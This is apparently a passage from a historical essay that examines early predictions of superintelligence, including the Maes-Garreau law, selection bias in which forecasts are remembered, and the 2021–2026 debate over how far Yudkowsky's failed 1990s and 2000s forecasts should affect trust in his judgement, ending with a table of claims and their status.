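If people predicted that superintelligence would arrive near the end of their own lives, each additional year of age would shorten the forecast by a year, and the correlation would be close to −1. The group found a correlation of −0.017, which means age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in forecasts. With so few predictions, the true correlation could easily be 0.2 in either direction, so the result rules out a strong effect but not a weak one.

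AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the law might still hold for other technologies. Copying a mind into a computer could save a person from death, while human-level AI wouldn't obviously do so. Maes looked at predictions about copying minds, and Armstrong and Sotala looked at predictions about human-level AI, so her observation remains untested. This matters for the Extropians, many of whom hoped the Singularity would let them live indefinitely.

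Later surveys have not supported the Maes-Garreau law. Answers to a 2022 survey of AI researchers showed almost no relationship between years of experience and expected date, though more experienced researchers tended to give slightly later dates. Experience is only a rough substitute for age, which the survey didn't ask for. An October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, although life expectancy had changed little between the two.

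### The twenty-year habit

Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for the pattern Finney had described in 1997, in which AI always stays about 20 to 30 years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future. So did 13 of 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 were distributed in much the same way. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the subject seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can say the prediction was wrong.

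They concluded that expertise did not help. The experts often disagreed by fifty years, and they had never had the feedback that lets a weather forecaster improve. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the non-experts might be repeating what experts told them. Armstrong replied that the two groups should then name the same calendar years, but they instead named dates a similar number of years after the time they were speaking. His "experts" also included software developers, so the comparison may hide differences between people who worked on AI and people who worked in related fields. Two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the favoured decade, so the habit is a tendency at most.

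This habit and Maes's pattern lead to the same predicted date for someone about sixty years old, but to dates about forty years apart for an eighteen-year-old.

### How old the forecasters would be

Yudkowsky was 18 when he calculated 2008. If he expected to live to 80, Maes's pattern would have led him to predict a year in the late 2050s. The twenty-year habit would have led him to a year between 2013 and 2022. Kelly's law is consistent with 2008, but it is just as consistent with 2025 and 2035, and Yudkowsky used all three dates, so it can't explain why he preferred the earliest. Clemmensen was older, but in 2001 he was saving to retire in about 2015, so he presumably also expected to live well beyond 2006.

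The law looks more plausible for the older writers:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | 1978 | 62 |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 and 2030 | 62 and 82 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 61 to 86 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | about 2025 | 46 |
| Yudkowsky | 1997 | 2008 | 29 |
| Kurzweil | by 2002 | 2029 | 81 |

Kurzweil is the best evidence that people predict what they hope to live to see. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. In 2024 he told an audience that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life for every year that passed, and after that more than a year. He plainly hopes to be alive then. But he derived his dates from curves of computing power, and a person of any age who accepts the same curves and the same estimate of the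 brain's computing power will get the same dates. AI Impacts' list of early forecasts includes several that rest on hardware in this way. One is Dani Eder's 1993 argument for 2035, which may be where Yudkowsky got the date he later credited to unnamed "others".

Moravec is a counterexample. His forecast date moved later for two decades and reached 2040, when he would be 92. If he had been predicting what he hoped to live to see, the date should have stayed within his likely lifetime as he aged.

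The early forecasters may still have been guilty of wishful thinking. Yudkowsky wanted to build the AI himself, and Clemmensen wanted the Singularity to come before more people died. Someone with either wish would want the earliest possible date at any age, so comparing forecast dates with lifespans can't detect this kind of wishful thinking. AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Yudkowsky would be hard to assess with that test too, because in 1999 he expected superhuman AI fairly soon but was pessimistic about human survival.

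### Which forecasts people hear about

Selection better explains the prominence of early dates. People who expect superintelligence in ten years have a stronger reason to write about it than people who expect it in 150 years, who will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* also describes how the record can favor early dates. Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original collection of predictions included Kurzweil's yes but not Kapor's no. Similarly, if ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects AI in a different decade, only those who expect it by 2050 will mention it.

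One way to measure such effects is to compare the predictions people volunteer in public with those they give when surveyed. In a crude comparison, AI Impacts found that survey respondents predicted dates roughly a decade later, with differences ranging from two years earlier to 23 years later.

The early decades of AI provide a clearer example. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the corrected collection expected AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. Yet when Donald Michie surveyed researchers in 1973, their most common answer for adult human-level intelligence was "More than 50 years". MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, considered his sample more representative than those in other surveys. Anyone who read only the public predictions would have thought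 the field much more optimistic than it was.

People's expectations about AI also affect which groups they join. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose it as a career. Among public predictions made since 2000, researchers working on general AI had a median of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. The comparison included only 13 general AI researchers and 16 others, and the general AI researchers may have known more. The Extropians list attracted members in much the same way, because believing in a near Singularity was a good reason to join and an even better reason to keep posting. Members could then mistake agreement for evidence, as Clemmensen did when he found that Yudkowsky shared his expectations.

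An average bias of about a decade is too small to move the Extropians' usual guess from 2035 to 2008. But readers don't remember the average forecast. Suppose 200 people, about the size of the early movement, had private guesses that formed a bell curve around 2035, with two-thirds of them between 2025 and 2045. The earliest guess would typically be 2007 or 2008. Nobody knows how the real guesses were distributed, but a group with fairly moderate opinions could easily have produced dates as early as Clemmensen's and Yudkowsky's.

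Later events further skewed which forecasts are remembered. Broderick preserved Clemmensen's paper. Yudkowsky became famous, so people searched the archives for what he had said as a teenager, and they repeated his 2021 date far more often than the ranges he gave. Kelly similarly kept the 2005 date and dropped the 2020 one. Selection also affects current forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of what people had predicted for that year, found that most had overestimated progress, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon.

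Selection can explain why these dates are still known, but not why anyone believed them. It can't explain why Yudkowsky moved his forecast from 2025 to 2008, since he was the same person on the same list. The reasons he gave Fehlinger, especially his confidence that he could design the program himself, explain that change better than his age does.

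## The dispute over what the early forecasts show, 2021 to 2026

By the 2020s Yudkowsky was best known for warning that AI would probably kill everyone. Few readers could check all his arguments, so many had to decide how far to trust his judgement, and they used his old forecasts as evidence. He had reluctantly brought up those forecasts himself in an essay attacking someone else's forecast.

### The essay of December 2021

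In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would transform the world. According to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, she gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She worked out how large a neural network would have to be to match a brain, how much computation its training would take, and when people could afford that much. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue mostly with imaginary versions of his opponents, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that this method repeated Moravec's mistake of 1988. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind.)

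He made the arrival date depend on three things: the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Anyone can plot the first, the second is much harder to plot, and he thought people know almost nothing about the third. As knowledge grows, the power needed falls, and AI becomes possible once the available power is enough. The brain shows only how much power evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

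The same growth in hardware can imply different arrival dates, depending on whether better methods reduce the computing power AI needs. Suppose AI needs a million times more computing power than people can afford, and affordable power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec assumed. If the requirement stays fixed, the wait is 40 years. It falls to 20 years if better methods also cut the requirement a thousandfold every twenty years, or to about 13 if a single discovery cuts it ten-thousandfold tomorrow.

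Yudkowsky also compared computing power with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. This is a good argument against treating the brain's computing power as a threshold, but a weaker one against using computing power in forecasts at all, because AI researchers often lacked computing power and never lacked 20 watts. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour had grown by only a few. He therefore thought forecasters should give computing power the most attention.

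Paul Christiano, another commenter, used evidence from chess. He estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Hardware mattered more if measured by the cost of winning, which modern hardware would have cut by far more than a thousandfold, but software mattered more if measured by quality of play, since more hardware would not bring the old program up to a modern standard. Both results are consistent with Yudkowsky's main point, since a price curve doesn't show when somebody will find the next method that can use the extra computing power.

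Yudkowsky was less convincing about his own expectations. He thought Cotra's dates were too late, and imagined opponents asking how he could know this if her calculation was uninformative. He granted the objection "some justice" and answered that he had a separate model in which AI came sooner, but he didn't derive a date from it. Alexander found that he offered few numbers, apart from even odds on 2030 in a not entirely serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. In 1996 Hanson could at least check the shrinking doublings. Yudkowsky did make one testable guess in the essay, that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. Language models have since gone much further, but developers also changed how they train them, so this wasn't a clean test.

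### Moravec's date and Yudkowsky's own

The dialogue's Moravec character expects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts", which several readers thought was unfair to the real Moravec. Christiano quoted the hardware dates in *Mind Children*, 2010 and 2030, and took Moravec to expect major effects from AI between those years. Daniel Kokotajlo passed on another reader's claim that the book put human-level machines in 2028. He then skimmed the book himself and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment, about Moravec's later work, that Moravec might have changed his argument after seeing ten more years pass.

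If these readers are right, Moravec's AI forecast has not failed, and his hardware forecast did well. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky said the ten-trillion-operation supercomputer arrived in 2008 and praised Moravec for nearly getting it right, although Moravec had already reported one in 2004. On their reading, the method's clearest failure by 2021 was Yudkowsky's own earlier forecast of 2008, which he had supported with a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. He mentions this only in passing, writing that the trick "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it" and asking readers to ignore that part.

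Yudkowsky said more about his early forecasts because Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, read a draft and thought he ought to acknowledge them. He then quoted the dates for superintelligence and nanowar from his message of March 1999, and explained that he disliked people who get something wrong and then argue that nobody else could do better. In his defence, he wrote that almost nobody put probability distributions on forecasts in 1999. But he did so himself three months after that message, when he gave a 95% range of 2005 to 2040. He gave several more probabilities over the next two years, and most of their ranges were too narrow.

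He also thought his younger self had one advantage over cautious forecasters. Because he was willing to look foolish, he could be "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", while someone who gave a very wide range might never find out they were wrong. This is fair, and it is why anyone can still score those forecasts. He was less fair to the record when he wrote that, for all he knew at nineteen, hard work might have produced AGI by 2005, and that the correct answer was "I don't know". In October 2001 he put 90% on the years from 2005 to 2020, which someone who doesn't know has no reason to do.

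He kept one of his old arguments, that because neurons are slow, engineers could build a mind with less computing power than a brain uses. In January 2001 this had been one of his reasons for dropping his forecast of 2025 and returning to 2008, the year he had first named in 1997. In 2021 he did not use it to predict a date.

### Garfinkel's case against deference

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", in which he gave humanity almost no chance of surviving AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, responded that June with "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He encouraged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments and agreed that the risk deserved serious attention, putting it at a low to middle single-digit percentage for this century. But he objected to people adopting Yudkowsky's estimate out of deference. He argued that they should trust Yudkowsky's judgement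 of the risk no more than that of any other clever person who had thought about it for a long time.

Two of Garfinkel's examples come from the early forecasts. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity by default. Garfinkel considered this informative because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later belief about AI. Both times, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he had thought about it for years and organised his work around it. Garfinkel could have strengthened his case by citing the message of March 1999, in which Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance.

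The other example is the Singularity Institute's guess that its AI would surpass people around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel criticised both the date and Yudkowsky's opinion of his own insight. He quoted "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", from 2005 or earlier, in which Yudkowsky described a deeper theory than the one he had published and thought a few brilliant people might be enough to carry out the project. If the piece dates from 2005, the latest year Garfinkel gives, Yudkowsky was still this confident after the fresh start he says he made in 2003.

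Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and expected a full review to look better for Yudkowsky. He wrote that it might be unfair to use something Yudkowsky had written at about twenty, and he put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%. Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the post beforehand, and his closest thing to a reply was the essay he had written six months earlier.

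That essay contradicts Garfinkel's claim that Yudkowsky had never publicly seemed to take his mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had also written in 2006 that he had thrown out all his earlier futurism. But he had not explained, as Garfinkel wanted him to, why nanotechnology failed to arrive or whether the mistake should make him less sure about AI.

### Youth, selection and credit for being early

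One defender compared citing the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's high-school essay on communism, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned everything from those years. Garfinkel replied that hardly any twenty-year-olds decide for themselves that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He is right that the forecast was more serious than a school essay. Its age is still some reason to discount it, since people can learn a lot in twenty years. Disowning a forecast after it fails is a weaker reason, unless the forecaster also changes the method behind it. Yudkowsky did stop calculating dates from hardware, but he didn't become less confident about catastrophe.

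The same defender thought the Institute's date sounded like the middle of a 70% range, because the Institute had called it "only a guess". Yudkowsky's message of October 2001 shows he was surer than that. His 90% forecast covered a Singularity from any source, which made it slightly easier to get right, but it still failed.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to how Garfinkel judged Yudkowsky's record. In the discussion below *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he wrote that most people have no such list of mistakes because they never made any big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. Yudkowsky had taken the risks of AI seriously long before most researchers did. Ngo thought it counted strongly in his favour that effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, had moved much closer to his views over the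 previous decade. That shift is good evidence only to the extent that they checked the arguments themselves, and Garfinkel worried that many had changed their minds because they trusted Yudkowsky.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker but didn't think this made his probability estimates reliable. As an example, he later said that the first person to take seriously the theory that Covid came from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

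Ngo and another researcher, Rohin Shah, then argued about how much an exaggerated probability matters. Ngo wrote that if Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something and ought to be 45% sure, a grant-maker will usually fund the same projects anyway. Shah replied that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would also kill everyone matters in only one future out of 10,000. At 50%, it matters in one out of two, which makes the work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand and wasn't certain that Yudkowsky held it, but his example still shows why Garfinkel cared about the number. Ngo is right that people can use someone's ideas without adopting his confidence, but funders dividing money between AI and pandemics need some estimate of both risks.

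Others doubted that Yudkowsky had a forecasting record at all. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post, the LessWrong user Jotto argued that a track record needs enough forecasts to rule out luck, all recorded in advance, with probabilities, and about clearly defined events. Yudkowsky's early forecasts meet part of this standard, because he recorded them publicly and gave some of them probabilities. Two of his widest ranges, the 90% range for the Singularity and the 95% range for nanotechnology, have ended, and both forecasts failed. If he had been well calibrated, the chance of missing both would have been between 0.5% and 5%, depending on how closely the two were connected. The misses are evidence that he was overconfident around 2000, but two forecasts are far too few to measure his judgement in 2022.

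Garfinkel later explained in the comments that the examples came from old papers and mailing lists he had read some years before. He had come away with the impression that a dramatic, overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He had meant to argue this in the post, but realised that he couldn't show the examples were representative, so he called them cherry-picked instead. He now thought he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or offered the post simply as some evidence. He still believed that the record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

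### The old dates in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reviewers went back to his early career. Transformer's *Book Review* described a man who set out to build AGI, soon realised it could be deadly, and turned to making it safe. The New Statesman (2025) also divided his thinking about AI into stages. In these accounts, the early years count in Yudkowsky's favour because he changed his mind on the most important question.

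Shariatmadari (2025) used Yudkowsky's early forecasts against him in a Guardian article, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He wrote that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That date was Yudkowsky's guess for when nanotechnology would arrive. Yudkowsky expected people to misuse it, but his date for a war was "before 2015", and he hoped to have a superintelligence ready first. Shariatmadari conceded that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger" and still be right.

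Boys Who Cried AI lists the nanotechnology forecast as closed and adds that Yudkowsky has acknowledged it was "badly miscalibrated". His closest known written statement is the 1999 passage of his 2021 essay, where he admits he was wrong but spends more words defending his younger self than explaining the error.

Other critics placed the failures in a longer pattern. In 2023 Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compared Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass starvation, and said events had proved him wrong "for decades". It repeated a question from Stewart Brand, once a supporter of Ehrlich, who had asked how many years the world must fail to end before people accept that the reason for expecting it was wrong. The question is a good one for nanotechnology, where Yudkowsky gave a range of dates that has passed. It doesn't work for the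 claim in the title of the 2025 book, which is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. Years in which nobody built one can't show whether that claim is true.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) listed AI after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among technological disasters that were supposed to end civilisation, but granted that each prediction needs its own assessment. Such a list is a reason to start out sceptical, but it is weaker evidence against predictions of extinction than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true.

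*Machines of Loving Grace* similarly sets Kurzweil's failed prediction of rejuvenation beside his newer promises. When someone asked him in 2024 whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, he answered "Absolutely". The comparison is fairer to Kurzweil than to Yudkowsky, because Kurzweil was still making the same kind of forecast about the same technology.

Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, was more interested in where the belief came from. He complained that people discuss how to control a superintelligence without explaining why they expect one, as if a bioethics conference debated fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He traced the habit to overlapping subcultures of the early 2000s, but the Extropians had it several years earlier, and Good had set out the main argument by 1964. A belief that starts among overexcited people on a mailing list can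 still be true. By 2026, actual AI systems were far better evidence of how close superintelligence was than the opinions of 1997.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made nearly the opposite complaint, that nobody can prove these predictions false. They had an interest in the matter because they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and that critics say will help destroy the world. They also found no standard argument or single text to answer. A reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated opponents who would accept only empirical evidence. The complaint doesn't apply to his forecasts of 1999 to 2001, which included years and probabilities and failed, whatever its merits as a criticism of his present views. He now rarely gives dates or probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether his forecasting has improved.

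### Where the dates stand

Vinge's forecast is the most important one still unresolved. The "thirty years" in his 1993 abstract ended in 2023, but he also gave a range of 2005 to 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky guessed that the thirty years were a joke at Vinge's own expense, alluding to Charles Platt's rule that AI is always thirty years away. But as Vinge reported it, Platt had said only that enthusiasts had been making such claims *for* thirty years. Yudkowsky thought the range was the more serious forecast and should replace the thirty-year figure. That seems right, because Vinge added the range to be more exact.

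The table gives the main claims as they stood in December 2026. Assigning a high probability to a date range that proved wrong is a clear forecasting error, but a missed target is a failed plan and gives little evidence of what its author expected.

| Claim | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen: Singularity by 2006 | latest possible year | failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1996: about 2025 | calculated year | failed |
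| Yudkowsky, 1997: 2008 | most probable year | failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1998: 2005 | target | missed |
| Yudkowsky, 2000: AI by 2010, ahead of nanotechnology | deadline | missed, but nanotechnology did not arrive either |
| Yudkowsky, 2000: nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 | 95% range | failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: Singularity between 2005 and 2020 | 90% range | failed |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: end of ordinary human life between 2010 and 2025 | two-thirds range | failed |
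| Yudkowsky, 1999: the same, between 2005 and 2040 | 95% range | open |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | range without a probability | open |
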